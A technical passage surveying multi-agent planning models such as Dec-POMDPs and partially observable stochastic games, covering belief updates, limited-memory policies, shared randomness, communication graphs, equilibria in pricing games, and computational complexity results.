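b′(s′) = η · Oᵢ(oᵢ′ | s′) · Σₛ b(s) · T(s, a, s′).

b is the old belief, oᵢ′ is the new observation, and η scales the results to sum to 1. Elsewhere, Huang and colleagues print the joint action in bold and give each agent's own action an index, but the a here is neither bold nor indexed. It must be the joint action, because the next state depends on what every agent does, so T(s, a, s′) is undefined for one agent's action alone.

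The formula works in the deliberation phase, where Huang and colleagues introduce it, because every agent then knows that nobody is acting. Once agents start acting, however, its result can be far from the correct probability. Suppose the tiger problem has a fourth step, and the first agent, having heard left twice, listens a third time while the second follows the tree. If the first agent takes only its own action into account, it still puts the tiger on the left with probability 0.97 before considering the third sound. But there is a 0.745 probability that the second agent has just opened a door, which would have reset the tiger's position at random. The correct probability is therefore 0.745 × 0.5 + 0.255 × 0.97 ≈ 0.62.

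An update that one agent could actually carry out has to keep track of the other agents' histories, written h₋ᵢ. If there are no messages and the agents' observation errors are independent, it is

b′(s′, h′₋ᵢ) = η · Oᵢ(oᵢ′ | s′) · Πⱼ Oⱼ(oⱼ′ | s′) · Σₛ b(s, h₋ᵢ) · Πⱼ πⱼ(aⱼ | hⱼ) · T(s, **a**, s′),

where j runs over the other agents and h′₋ᵢ is h₋ᵢ with their latest actions and observations added. In place of the unobserved actions, the agent uses the probability that each of the others, with a given history, would have taken them. A message would add one more factor, the probability that a sender with that history would have written it. The agent must know the others' policies, and the number of histories it has to track grows at every step.

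### Policies with limited memory

Real agents can't store unlimited histories. The simplest restriction is to let the policy depend only on the last k observations. Oliehoek notes that this generally reduces the reward, because the complete history gives the most accurate picture of the state. Exceptions include team problems in which each agent's actions affect only its own part of the environment and the agents' observations together reveal the whole state. In these problems, at least one optimal joint policy uses only each agent's latest observation.

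A *finite-state controller* uses a fixed amount of memory more flexibly. It has a finite set of memory states, a rule that gives an action for each memory state, and a rule that gives the next memory state after each observation. Researchers often use these controllers for runs that never end, where a policy tree would be infinite.

A controller with a few memory states and a policy that remembers only the last few observations can behave quite differently even when they use similar amounts of memory. An agent alone in the tiger's hallway might want to open a door only when it is at least 95% sure where the tiger is. It can use a controller with five memory states, −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, which record how many more times it has heard left than right. It listens until the count reaches 2 or −2, opens the door on the quieter side, and starts again at 0. The count is enough because the probability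 that the tiger is behind each door depends only on it. An agent that remembers only its last two sounds, and opens a door when they agree, opens the right door too early after hearing right, left, left. It acts as if it were 97% sure, but the first sound lowers the probability to 85%.

A language model's memory is limited by its *context window*, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. When the transcript of a run outgrows the window, the surrounding software may drop the oldest part, so the policy acts on a truncated history. The software may instead have the model summarise the old text and continue from the summary. This is closer to the five-state controller, except that the model writes its own summary and may leave out something that matters later. A model with a fixed window and no outside storage is technically a finite-state controller, because only finitely many texts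 fit into the window, though far too many to list.

Truncation also removes the perfect recall on which Kuhn's theorem depends. A language model usually draws its words at random as it writes, so by default it randomises at each decision. It can imitate a mixed policy by choosing a plan at random, writing it down and following it, but only while the plan stays in the window. If the visible text contains no step count, the model may face the same text at two different steps, as the driver does at the two exits. Piccione and Rubinstein rule out external memory aids in their analysis, but software designers can provide one, such as a file of notes. The tuple can represent the file if the file is part of the state, writing to it is an action and reading it is an observation.

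### A coin that only the team can see

Kuhn's theorem applies to one agent at a time. It doesn't allow a group to draw a joint plan at random, because the agents in the tuple randomise independently given their local histories. This rules out a shared random choice in, for example, a game where two teammates each say "heads" or "tails" while an opponent tries to guess what they will say. The team wins if the teammates say the same thing and the opponent guesses wrong.

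Suppose the teammates say heads with probabilities p and q. If the opponent guesses tails, the team wins with probability pq. If the opponent guesses heads, it wins with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). The product of these probabilities is p(1 − p) · q(1 − q), which is at most 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, so the smaller one is at most 1/4. An opponent who knows p and q can therefore limit the team's probability of winning to at most 1/4, and the team can guarantee 1/4 by setting both p and q to 1/2. If the teammates can see a coin that is hidden from the opponent, both can say what it shows. They then always match, and the opponent guesses wrong half the time, so they win with probability 1/2.

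*Correlated strategies and team coordination* (Farina, 2021) derives the same 1/4 for a version with the opponent's labels swapped, in which the team wins if all three say the same thing. Farina also shows that the team can win at least half the time without a coin if the opponent has to fix its probabilities before the team chooses, because both teammates can then say whatever the opponent is less likely to guess.

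Carminati and colleagues credit *Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (von Stengel and Koller, 1997) with the first study of the general framework of such team games. They also show that such a team is equivalent to a single player with imperfect recall. A coordinator who makes both teammates' choices, but has forgotten the first when making the second, is in the same position as the agent that picked L or R twice. Randomising separately at each choice corresponds to teammates with private coins, while drawing a complete plan at the start corresponds to teammates with a shared coin.

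Choosing actions at random helps only when an opponent could otherwise predict them. In a Dec-POMDP, all agents share one reward, so the expected reward from drawing a joint plan at random is the average of the plans' expected rewards, which is never higher than that of the best plan.

To include a shared coin in the model, the modeller makes it an observation. The state gets an extra component c, which is heads or tails with probability 1/2 each. Both teammates observe c before they act, and the opponent doesn't. Each policy still depends only on its own agent's history, but the histories now have something in common, and the probability that the teammates take actions a₁ and a₂ becomes

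½ · π₁(a₁ | heads) π₂(a₂ | heads) + ½ · π₁(a₁ | tails) π₂(a₂ | tails).

If both policies copy the coin, the agents play two heads with probability 1/2, two tails with probability 1/2, and never mismatch. No pair of independent coins can produce this distribution. Kovařík and colleagues mention an extension of their model that suits this case, with observations that are public within a subset of the agents. Farina suggests that teammates who can't talk before the game could generate the shared coin flip by feeding the reading of a common clock into a random number generator. A modeller who leaves such a clock out of the observations will underestimate what the team can do.

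Agents can also share randomness only partially. In *Dicey Games*, Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini (2026) study a team of three who must all match the opponent's choice of heads or tails. The team wins with probability 1/8 if each member randomises privately and 1/2 if all three share a source of randomness. Each pair may instead share a source that the third member can't see. If two members then use their common source and the third ignores the sources it shares with them, the team wins with probability 1/4. The team does better if each source produces a random number between 0 and 1, and each member says heads if both numbers it sees are at least about 0.35 and tails otherwise. This raises the probability of winning to about 0.278, which Brice and colleagues prove is the best possible.

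A shared coin can let teammates hide the meaning of a public message from an opponent. In an example from Carminati and colleagues, one teammate sees a hidden bit and sends a one-bit signal that both the other teammate and the opponent can read. The team wins only if the other teammate guesses the bit correctly and the opponent guesses wrong. Without a shared coin, any signal that helps the teammate helps the opponent equally. If the teammates share a coin that the opponent can't see, the sender can send the true bit on heads and the opposite bit on tails. The other teammate can then always recover the bit, while the opponent learns nothing from the signal and is wrong half the time.

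## What does the communication graph add?

A modeller can rewrite any POSG that has a communication graph as a POSG without one, and the agents can do exactly as well in the new model. The graph is still worth writing down because it makes it easy to see which agents could have learned what, and because a researcher can change it while keeping everything else the same.

### Rewriting the graph as actions and observations

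The rewriting moves each part of the communication system into an entry that the plain model already has:

- An action now includes what the agent sends. In a group of n agents with a message set M, each agent chooses one element of Aᵢ and, for each of the n − 1 others, either a message from M or silence.
- The state becomes (s, t, q), where s is the old state, t is a clock and q is a list of pending messages.
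- After each joint action, s changes with the old probabilities and t goes up by 1. A message from i to j enters q if C(i, j, t) = 1 and disappears otherwise.
- Agent i observes what it would have observed before, plus any messages for it in q.
- Rewards still depend only on s and the original actions.

The clock is needed because C depends on time, while the transition probabilities of a POSG don't. If the graph repeats every seven steps, the clock needs only seven values. The list q is needed if observations depend only on the state, as in Huang and colleagues' definition. If observations can also depend on the last joint action, a message can go directly from the sender's action into the receiver's observation.

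The drawback, again, is a much larger set of actions. If each of the three observers can send one bit or nothing to each of the other two, each observer has 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 actions instead of 2, and the group has 18³ = 5,832 joint actions. With ten agents, each would have 2 × 3⁹ = 39,366 actions.

In this version an agent chooses its message and its action together, so a message can only influence what the receiver does at the next step. *Formal Models and Algorithms for Decentralized Control of Multiple Agents* (Seuken and Zilberstein, 2005) gives a construction that lets agents read their messages before they act again. It starts from the Dec-POMDP-Com, a Dec-POMDP with a separate set of messages and a penalty for sending each one, in which every message goes to all the other agents at once. The construction turns this into an ordinary Dec-POMDP by adding a flag to the state that switches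 between 0 and 1. Agents act on the environment when the flag is 0 and only send messages when it is 1. This doubles the number of states, but the number of actions each agent has is now the sum of its environment actions and messages instead of their product. For example, an observer with two environment actions and three messages (0, 1 or silence) has 2 + 3 = 5 actions.

The construction works, but the proof needs two small repairs. Each original step becomes two, so the horizon must double, which Seuken and Zilberstein don't mention. They also give probability 0 to every transition that follows an out-of-place action, such as a pick during a message step. In a Dec-POMDP the transition probabilities must sum to 1 for every joint action, so the modeller needs a default, for instance that a pick during a message step counts as silence.

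Their definition of equivalence is also weaker than it sounds. They call two models equivalent if the question "can the team earn more than K?" is complete for the same complexity class in both, meaning roughly that it is equally hard to answer in the worst case. By that standard, a Dec-POMDP is also equivalent to a puzzle about tiling a grid, so this kind of equivalence tells us little about what either can describe. The construction itself proves more than the definition requires, because it matches each joint policy in one model with a joint policy in the other that earns the same reward. It doesn't require the agents to share a reward, so it also works for a POSG, and it maps equilibria to equilibria.

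Seuken and Zilberstein prove the same kind of equivalence for two more models, which give each agent an explicit belief state. Their proofs assume perfect recall, so the belief state is simply the agent's history.

### Talking by acting

Agents can also share information without sending messages. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, a paper that dates from 2004, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) distinguish three ways of sharing information. In *direct* communication, one agent sends another a message. In *indirect* communication, one agent's action affects what another observes. For example, two robots might agree in advance to meet at one place if the first sees the second at location A, and at another place otherwise. The second robot can then signal the meeting place by where it stands. Agents can also observe a *common feature* that none of them controls, such as the weather,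 and agree to meet in one place if the sun shines and in another if it doesn't. The shared coin that let two teammates match their choices was a common feature.

Goldman and Zilberstein show how to turn direct communication into indirect communication by adding a single bit to the state. While the bit is 1, each agent announces its latest observation as its action. The other agent observes the announcement with certainty, the rest of the state stays the same, and the bit returns to 0. Their proof covers only teams whose observations together reveal the whole state, and it assumes that all messages cost the same and that the possible messages are the possible observations. Seuken and Zilberstein's flag does the same job without these restrictions, so the conversion doesn't require them.

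For the same teams, Goldman and Zilberstein prove that no set of messages does better than exchanging observations, as long as every message carries the same penalty. The combined observations already give the full state, so other messages can't add information about it. The result can fail when penalties differ. For example, a robot might do just as well by sending only one of its two coordinates, or its distance from a landmark that both robots know, if that message carries a smaller penalty.

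A communication graph doesn't show every way agents can inform each other, because they can also communicate indirectly. Even if every entry of C is 0, two nodes on the broadcast channel can learn about each other from collisions, and Witsenhausen's first controller can signal to the second by shifting a number. To establish that one agent cannot inform another, a modeller has to check the transition and observation probabilities as well as the graph's arrows.

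### Three observers with links

The three observers have no indirect channel because their picks end the run, so they are a good test of what links alone can do. Suppose they observe the hidden state once, have two message steps, and then pick. Each observation is still right with probability 0.8, independently of the others, and the team earns 1 only if all three picks are right.

First suppose the link from agent 1 to agent 2 is open in the first message step, and the link from agent 2 to agent 3 is open in the second. Agent 1 sends its observation to agent 2, which forwards it to agent 3. All three pick what agent 1 saw, so they are all correct with probability 0.80. No joint policy can do better, because agent 1 receives no messages and so can't be correct more often than that.

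If the order is reversed, agent 2 has only its own observation to send when the link from 2 to 3 opens, and agent 1's message arrives too late for agent 2 to pass it on. Agent 2 can still copy agent 1, but agent 3 has to decide from the observations of agents 2 and 3. These are both right with probability 0.64 and disagree with probability 0.32, in which case agent 3 can only guess. Agent 3 is therefore right with probability 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80, the same as with one observation. Agents 1 and 3 rely on separate evidence, so they are both right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which is the best the team can do. The team would also reach 0.64 with only the link from 1 to 2, so the link from 2 to 3 adds nothing.

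If all six links are open in one message step, every agent learns all three observations and can pick whatever the majority saw. The majority is right if at least two observations are right, which has probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896. The team can get the same value with four messages instead of six if it uses both steps. Agents 2 and 3 send their observations to agent 1 in the first step, and agent 1 sends the majority back to them in the second.

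| Open links | Observations agent 1 can know | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Best value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.512 |
| 2 → 3, then 1 → 2 | 1 | 1, 2 | 2, 3 | 0.64 |
| 1 → 2, then 2 → 3 | 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.80 |
| all six at once | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.896 |

The second and third rows contain the same two arrows, so a drawing that ignored time would show the chain 1 → 2 → 3 for both and suggest that agent 1 can inform agent 3 in either case. To tell the rows apart, we need the idea of a *time-respecting path*, a chain of arrows that are open at successively later times. *Assigning times to minimise reachability in temporal graphs* (2018) defines a strict version, in which each arrow's time must be later than the one before, and a weak version, in which consecutive arrows may have the same time. It also notes that the agents reachable by such paths are always a subset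 of those reachable when time is ignored.

The right version depends on how quickly agents can forward a message. The strict version is right if messages arrive at the start of the next round, as in the grid game of Chu and colleagues. If the agents instead run one after another within a round, and each reads what its predecessors have just written, the weak version applies. For the three observers, opening 1 → 2 and 2 → 3 in the same step is worth 0.64 under the strict version and 0.80 under the weak one.

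*Temporal Networks* (2011) points out that, unlike with ordinary paths, a time-respecting path from i to j and another from j to k don't guarantee one from i to k, because the second may end before the first is complete. Paths also exist only within a window of time. In the better of the two orders above, anything agent 1 learned after the first message step would never reach agent 3.

The table's columns come from the following procedure. Each agent starts with a set containing only its own observation. At each step, every open arrow adds the contents of the sender's set to the receiver's, using the sets as they stood before the step. An agent's policy can depend only on observations in its final set, which gives the upper bounds above. The sets don't show whether the agents will agree, or whether each knows what the others have learned.

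A path also shows only that information could arrive. *MOC* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies groups of language models that run in sequence along a graph without cycles. Normally each agent reads only the responses of its direct predecessors, so a finding from further back arrives only if the agents in between repeat it, and they tend to paraphrase and leave things out. Guan and colleagues keep the graph but let each agent also read the original responses of agents several arrows back. This makes the input longer, so they use a small language model to merge overlapping responses. Reading two arrows back worked best. The new scheme raised accuracy on the algebra benchmark AQuA by 6.77% for one mid-sized model, Gemma-2-27B, but on the broader benchmark MMLU-Pro the gain for the larger DeepSeek-V3.2 was only 0.82%.

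Guan and colleagues present this as changing the messages while keeping the graph fixed. In the notation of Huang and colleagues, it would be a change to the graph, because an agent that directly reads another agent's response has an arrow from that agent. Anyone who wants to vary only the graph therefore first has to decide what counts as an arrow.

### Cost, delay and loss

So far, every message has arrived immediately and reliably, with no penalty for sending it. A plain POSG can also represent penalties, delays and lost messages. The modeller subtracts a penalty from the reward for each message sent, keeps a delayed message in q for longer, or removes a message from q with some probability.

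In Goldman and Zilberstein's model, sending a message carries a penalty and silence does not. The penalty can represent bandwidth, the risk of revealing something to a competitor, or the computation needed to decide what to send. Suppose each message subtracts c from the three observers' team payoff. With the links 1 → 2 and then 2 → 3, sending both messages earns 0.80 − 2c, which is better than the 0.512 they get without communicating if c is below 0.144. The agents can send fewer messages by using silence as a signal. If agent 1 sends a message only when it sees R, agent 2 can read silence as L, and agent 2 can signal to agent 3 in the same way. The team then sends one message on average and earns 0.80 − c, so communicating is worthwhile up to c = 0.288.

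The standard model of delay gives each agent everyone's complete history up to k steps ago. If k is 1, agents can work out the latest joint action from the joint policy and the shared history, but they don't yet know the latest observations. Even a short delay can matter when links open and close. If agent 1's message takes one step longer to reach agent 2, it arrives too late for the link to agent 3, and the team's value falls from 0.80 to 0.64.

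On a *lossy* link, some messages never arrive. Suppose each message on the chain is lost with probability 0.1, independently of the others. An agent can copy the answer it receives, or follow its own observation if no message arrives. Agent 2 sends agent 3 the answer it will pick. If agent 1 is right, agent 2 is right with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98, and the same goes for agent 3 if agent 2 is right. The team earns 0.8 × 0.98² ≈ 0.77. Losses also make silence a less reliable signal of L, because agent 1 may have seen R and sent a message that got lost.

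### Schedules, states and choices

C(i, j, t) is a schedule, so agents can plan around the links but can't affect them. Two robots with short-range radios don't fit this description, because their movements determine whether they are close enough to talk.

In *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control*, Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray (2026) argue that existing models of costly, delayed, noisy or intermittent communication treat the channel as separate from the environment, so communication affects what agents do but their actions don't affect communication. In their *semi-decentralised POMDP*, each agent has a variable τᵢ, the time until it can next share information, whose probabilities can depend on the state and the agents' actions. All agents with τᵢ = 0 pool their memories on a common "blackboard" and choose their actions jointly from what is on it. The others act on their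 own histories. Because actions can affect when agents are able to communicate, an agent may take a detour to regain contact if what it will learn is worth the lost time.

In graph terms, at each step arrows run in both directions between all the agents that can currently share, and there are no other arrows. The basic version allows only one such group at a time, although Al-Husseini and colleagues say it could be extended to several.

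The model includes four earlier models as special cases. If no agent can ever share information, it is a Dec-POMDP. If all agents always share information, it is a multiagent POMDP, in which the team can plan like a single agent that chooses everyone's actions. With suitable rules for what enters each agent's memory, it can also reproduce the k-step delay model and the Dec-POMDP-Com, which has costly messages.

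Al-Husseini and colleagues go further and call all four equivalent to their model. This is reasonable for the Dec-POMDP, because its state can include the sharing times and its observations can include the shared histories, much as in the rewriting above. It is misleading for the multiagent POMDP. Their proof shows that a fully connected team could imitate a partly connected one by ignoring some of its information, but the best policy for a fully connected team would use that information and usually get more reward, as their results show.

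Those results compare the best achievable values with no sharing, with sharing only in certain situations, and with constant sharing. The longer version of *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (2026) specifies when two agents can share in each problem:

| Problem and horizon | The agents can share when | Never share | Share when possible | Always share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger, 8 steps | both listen (75% chance) | 12.22 | 27.22 | 47.72 |
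| Firefighting, 5 steps | both are at the same house | −7.07 | −7.07 | −6.98 |
| Box pushing, 4 steps | both are on marked squares | 98.59 | 99.56 | 99.56 |
| Mars rovers, 5 steps | both are at or next to the same unfinished survey site | 13.27 | 13.27 | 14.39 |
| Mars rovers, 5 steps | both are at or next to the same unfinished drill site | 13.27 | 14.39 | 14.39 |
| Medical evacuation, 7 steps | one has arrived and the other is a square away (in most such states) | 3.27 | 6.36 | 6.62 |

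The two rows for the Mars rovers are the most informative because they differ only in where the rovers can talk. Links near the drill sites are as good as constant contact, while links near the survey sites are useless, probably because drilling requires both rovers at once and surveying requires only one. This result depends on the horizon, though. With four steps, links at the survey sites capture about half of the possible gain.

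In other systems the agents themselves decide who talks to whom. *Synthesis of Communication Policies for Multi-Agent Systems Robust to Communication Restrictions* (Soudijani and Dimitrova, 2025) considers a team of N agents of which only K may exchange detailed information at any step. A *communication policy* chooses the K agents. It can't depend on the agents' private information, since otherwise they would have to communicate to find out who may communicate. Soudijani and Dimitrova therefore split each agent's state into a public part, such as the region a robot is in, and a private part, such as its exact position. The policy uses only the public part. Agents outside the chosen group act on their own estimates of where the others are.

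In Soudijani and Dimitrova's example, three robots have to reach their targets without colliding, and only two may talk at a time. The first two robots each have one target at the top of the grid and one at the bottom. If they both go to the top, they need to talk to each other and the third can ignore them. If one of them goes to the bottom instead, it needs to talk to the third. If both go to the bottom, all three need to talk at once, which the limit doesn't allow, so a good plan avoids this. Because the routes determine which robots need to talk, Soudijani and Dimitrova compute the routes and the choice of speakers together.

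In the model by Jiang and colleagues, the agents also determine their own links, but each agent separately chooses how to communicate. The graph results from these choices, so the agents don't have to agree on it first.

A plain POSG can represent all of these systems. If links follow a schedule, the state must include a clock. Links that depend on the state need no clock, because the transition rule can already depend on the state. If agents choose their links, those choices become part of their actions.

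### Links in training and links in action

In some papers, what agents send over the communication graph does not enter their local histories. In *Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents*, linked agents exchange the parameters of their *critics*, the parts of the learning system that estimate how much reward an action will bring, rather than their observations or intended actions. In one version, each agent regularly replaces its critic's parameters with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours'. If each agent gives weight only to itself, the agents learn separately, and if all weights are equal, they end up with the same critic. A gentler version instead penalises an agent when its critic differs from its neighbours'.

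In a test where agents had to spread out to cover a set of landmarks, neither version outperformed agents that learned without links. With ten agents, the averaging version was unstable.

Links used only during training influence which joint policy the agents learn. Removing them after training changes nothing, because no policy takes a message as input. If agents use a link while acting, however, removing it can change what an agent knows and therefore what it does. Even if the three observers trained with all six links open, their value could not exceed 0.512 if they then had to pick without any.

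## Does the model say what the group will do?

With the same tuple and no links, the three observers earn between 0 and 0.512 on average, depending on their policies. The tuple specifies what the agents can observe, do and gain, but not what they will do.

If the agents already exist, as in a team of language models, the modeller can take their policies as given and run the system many times. Otherwise the modeller needs a rule, which game theorists call a *solution concept*, to select joint policies. Different solution concepts often select different joint policies for the same tuple.

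### Rules for selecting a joint policy

If all agents share one reward, the obvious rule is the *team optimum*, the joint policy with the highest expected reward. With a finite horizon, at least one always exists, but there may be several. If the observers' accuracy is only 0.75, "always L" and "always R" are both optimal, each with a value of 0.5. Observers who choose separately between these policies may end up with a combination worth 0.

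When agents have separate rewards, a modeller can start by discarding dominated plans. One plan *dominates* another if it never gives its agent less reward, whatever the other agents do, and sometimes gives more. Bernstein and colleagues point out that any POSG with a finite horizon can be treated as a game in which each agent makes a single choice of a whole policy tree. The modeller deletes dominated trees, checks whether any of the remaining trees are now dominated, and repeats. Each further round requires a stronger assumption about what the agents know of one another's rationality.

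This usually leaves many possibilities. For the three observers, it removes only the plan "pick the opposite of what you observed". The other three plans remain because each is the best reply to some choice by the other two agents. That leaves 27 joint policies, with values from 0 to 0.512.

The usual way to narrow them down is to require a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent gains by deviating alone. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one if players may randomise (Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2018, *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets*). A POSG with a finite horizon and finite sets of states, actions and observations is a finite game over policy trees, so it has one too. Every team optimum is a Nash equilibrium, but not every Nash equilibrium is a team optimum. For example, if all three observers always pick L, they earn 0.5, and any one that starts following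 its observation lowers the team's value to 0.4. The definition also assumes that the other agents' policies stay fixed when one agent deviates, which is questionable if they all run the same program.

Agents that can see a common random signal have more options. Suppose each node on the broadcast channel now cares only about its own message. A node earns 1 if it sends alone, −1 if the messages collide and 0 if it waits. A single step has three Nash equilibria: the first node sends and the second waits, the reverse, or each sends with probability 1/2, in which case both earn 0 on average. If both nodes can see the same coin flip, they can agree that the first sends on heads and the second on tails. Each then earns 1/2 on average, and neither gains by breaking the agreement, since sending out of turn causes a collision and waiting on its own turn earns nothing.

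In a *correlated equilibrium*, a shared signal recommends actions, and no agent gains by replacing a recommended action with another. *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* (Liu and Zhang, 2023) extends this definition to POSGs. It also uses a looser version, the *coarse correlated equilibrium*, in which no agent gains by deciding at the outset to ignore all recommendations and follow its own policy. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse one, so both exist whenever a Nash equilibrium does. The looser concepts are generally easier to compute but rule out fewer outcomes.

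### Three sellers and their many equilibria

*On Bellman's Optimality Principle for zs-POSGs* (Buffet, Dibangoye and colleagues, 2020) notes that all Nash equilibria have the same value in a game between two players with exactly opposed interests. In such a game, the tuple and the solution concept together predict each player's average payoff. In most other games, the equilibria can have very different values.

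Suppose three sellers offer the same product, which costs each of them 10 per unit. At every step, three customers each buy one unit from the cheapest seller, provided the price is at most 20. The sellers set their prices at the same time, tied sellers share the customers equally, and everyone sees the prices afterwards. If there is only one step, no seller can make a profit in equilibrium, because whenever the lowest price is above 10, some seller would gain by undercutting it slightly.

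Now let the market run without end, with discount factor δ. Each seller follows this policy: charge 20 as long as everyone always has, and charge 10 for ever once anyone has charged anything else. While they all follow it, each seller earns 10 per step, for a total of

10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10/(1 − δ).

A seller that slightly undercuts the others serves all three customers and earns almost 30 once, then nothing. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if 10/(1 − δ) ≥ 30, or δ ≥ 2/3. The threat is credible because once the other two charge 10, a seller can do no better than charge 10 too. With n sellers, the same calculation gives δ ≥ 1 − 1/n. If δ is the probability that the market survives to the next step, a market with δ = 2/3 lasts three steps on average.

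Replacing 20 with any other price above 10 multiplies both sides of the inequality by the same factor. So if δ is at least 2/3, every price from 10 to 20 is an equilibrium price, and a seller's profit can be anything from 0 to 10 per step. Only experiments can show which of these prices actual pricing programs settle on.

The condition also depends on the observation map. If sellers notice an undercut only after two steps, the undercutter earns almost 30 twice, and the condition becomes 10/(1 − δ) ≥ 30 + 30δ. This simplifies to δ² ≥ 2/3, so δ must be at least about 0.82.

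A known last round changes the result. Suppose all the sellers know that the market closes after step 100. At step 100 they have no future profits to protect, so competition reduces their profit to zero. Nothing they do at step 99 can change that, so competition reduces their profit to zero at step 99 too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier step, so the sellers earn nothing at any step, however patient they are.

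This argument fails, however, if prices have to be whole numbers. A single step then has a second equilibrium in which all three sellers charge 11 and earn 1 each, since undercutting to 10 earns nothing. The sellers can now plan to charge 20 for the first 83 steps and 11 for the last 17, and to switch to 10 for good if anyone deviates. A seller that undercuts to 19 at step 83 earns 27 and then nothing, which is no better than the 10 + 17 = 27 it would earn from then on by keeping to the plan. Undercutting at an earlier step earns less than keeping to the plan. Rounding prices to whole numbers for convenience may therefore change the prediction from no profit to near-permanent cooperation.

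### How many plans there are

After choosing a solution concept, the modeller still has to compute what it selects. If an agent has two possible actions and two possible observations, its policy tree for h steps has 2ʰ − 1 nodes, and each node can hold either action, so there are 2^(2ʰ − 1) possible trees.

| Horizon | Nodes in a tree | Plans per agent | Joint plans for two agents |
|---|---|---|---|
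| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 64 |
| 3 | 7 | 128 | 16,384 |
| 4 | 15 | 32,768 | about 1.1 billion |
| 5 | 31 | about 2.1 billion | about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ |

The broadcast channel has these numbers of actions and observations. Bernstein and colleagues used it to compare their dynamic programming algorithm with a brute-force method. Both build plans backwards from the last step. The brute-force method keeps every plan, while their algorithm prunes plans that an agent never needs before extending the rest by one step. Pruning a short plan also removes every longer plan that contains it.

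On a machine with 2 gigabytes of memory, the brute-force method finished horizon 3 but not horizon 4. A plan's value depends on the state and on the other node's plan, so with 5 states, a full table for horizon 4 has 5 × 32,768², or about 5.4 billion, entries for each node. The pruning algorithm completed horizon 4 with only about 1% as many plans and found the pair of plans with a value of 3.89. But the number of plans still grows quickly. If each node kept about 330 plans at horizon 4, it would have more than 200,000 to consider at horizon 5.

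### What the worst case rules out

A better algorithm might avoid this growth in some problems, but not in all of them. In 2000, Bernstein and colleagues studied how hard it is to decide whether a given Dec-POMDP has a joint policy that earns at least K within a given horizon. For an MDP, an algorithm can answer this question in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For a POMDP, the question is complete for PSPACE, which means that it is among the hardest problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory. For a Dec-POMDP with two or more agents, it is complete for NEXP, the class of problems in which a proposed solution may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check.

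The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a Dec-POMDP. The puzzle is to decide whether given kinds of square tile can fill a square grid of a given size, when only certain kinds may lie next to each other and the tile in the first corner is fixed. In the Dec-POMDP, the environment picks two grid positions at random and reveals one to each agent, bit by bit. Each agent then names a kind of tile. The team loses a point if the answers are inconsistent, for instance if the agents name different kinds for the same position, or kinds that can't be neighbours for adjacent positions.

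Neither agent knows which position the other has seen, so they can guarantee no loss only if both follow the same correct tiling of the whole grid. A single agent that saw both positions could choose two answers that fit together. For a grid with about a million squares on each side, the two agents receive only 80 bits in total, but their policies must give an answer for each of about a trillion positions.

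Since P and NEXP are provably different, no algorithm can solve every Dec-POMDP in polynomial time, whether or not P equals NP. Bernstein and colleagues add that the worst cases most likely take doubly exponential time. Even approximating the optimum is NEXP-hard, according to a 2003 result by Rabinovich and colleagues that Goldman and Zilberstein cite.

Some restricted problems are much easier. In the simplest case that Goldman and Zilberstein describe, the problem splits into one MDP per agent, because each agent fully observes and controls its own part of the state and the team's reward is the sum of separate rewards. *Competition adds complexity* (Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2007) shows that the cooperative problem is also easier, though still NP-complete, if agents may react only to their latest observation. The best such policy may earn much less reward than one that uses memory.

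Their main result concerns whether one of two competing teams has policies that give each of its members a positive expected reward, whatever the other team does. This problem is complete for NEXP^NP, the class of problems that an NEXP algorithm can solve if it can also call a solver for NP problems. The algorithm guesses one team's policies, then needs the solver to check them against every possible reply. Allen's *Complexity of Self-Preserving, Team-Based Competition in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* obtains the same class for two competing teams under one definition of rational competition.

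In the worst case, though, a problem with two opponents is probably easier to solve than one with two teammates. If the opponents are single agents with opposed interests and may randomise, a linear program finds an equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the game tree. The tree grows exponentially with the horizon, while the number of plans grows doubly exponentially. Each opponent has perfect recall, which a team treated as a single player lacks.

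With an infinite horizon, the problem is *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm can answer every case correctly, even with unlimited time. This is true even for one agent. If its observations carry no information, its plan is just a list of actions, and the problem is to decide whether some list reaches a goal with more than a given probability. This amounts to an undecidable question about probabilistic finite automata, which are machines that change state at random as they read symbols. An algorithm that tries longer and longer lists will eventually find a good enough one if it exists, but there is no general rule for when to stop if none does.

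Near-optimal answers are still possible if future rewards are discounted. With δ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the discounted rewards after step 66 total less than 0.01, so a planner can ignore them. Buffet and colleagues use this kind of cut-off for two-player games with opposed interests. However, 66 steps is still far too many to search through every plan.

### How shared information helps

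When agents freely share all their observations, the team can plan like a single agent, and the complexity of planning falls from NEXP to PSPACE. Liu and Zhang look for conditions that make planning easier still. One is a suitable pattern of sharing, such as sharing with a one-step delay, which leaves only each agent's latest observation private.

The other condition is *observability*, which requires the agents' combined observations to carry enough information about the state. If two beliefs about the state differ by some amount, the observation probabilities they imply must differ by at least γ times that amount. For one of the three observers, γ is 0.6, because a signal that is right with probability 0.8 is equivalent to a sensor that shows the true state with probability 0.6 and otherwise shows L or R at random.

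Liu and Zhang prove that under either condition alone, finding even an approximate equilibrium of any of the three kinds is PSPACE-hard, including when agents share a reward or have exactly opposed interests. When both conditions hold, their algorithm takes *quasi-polynomial* time for several standard sharing patterns, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential.

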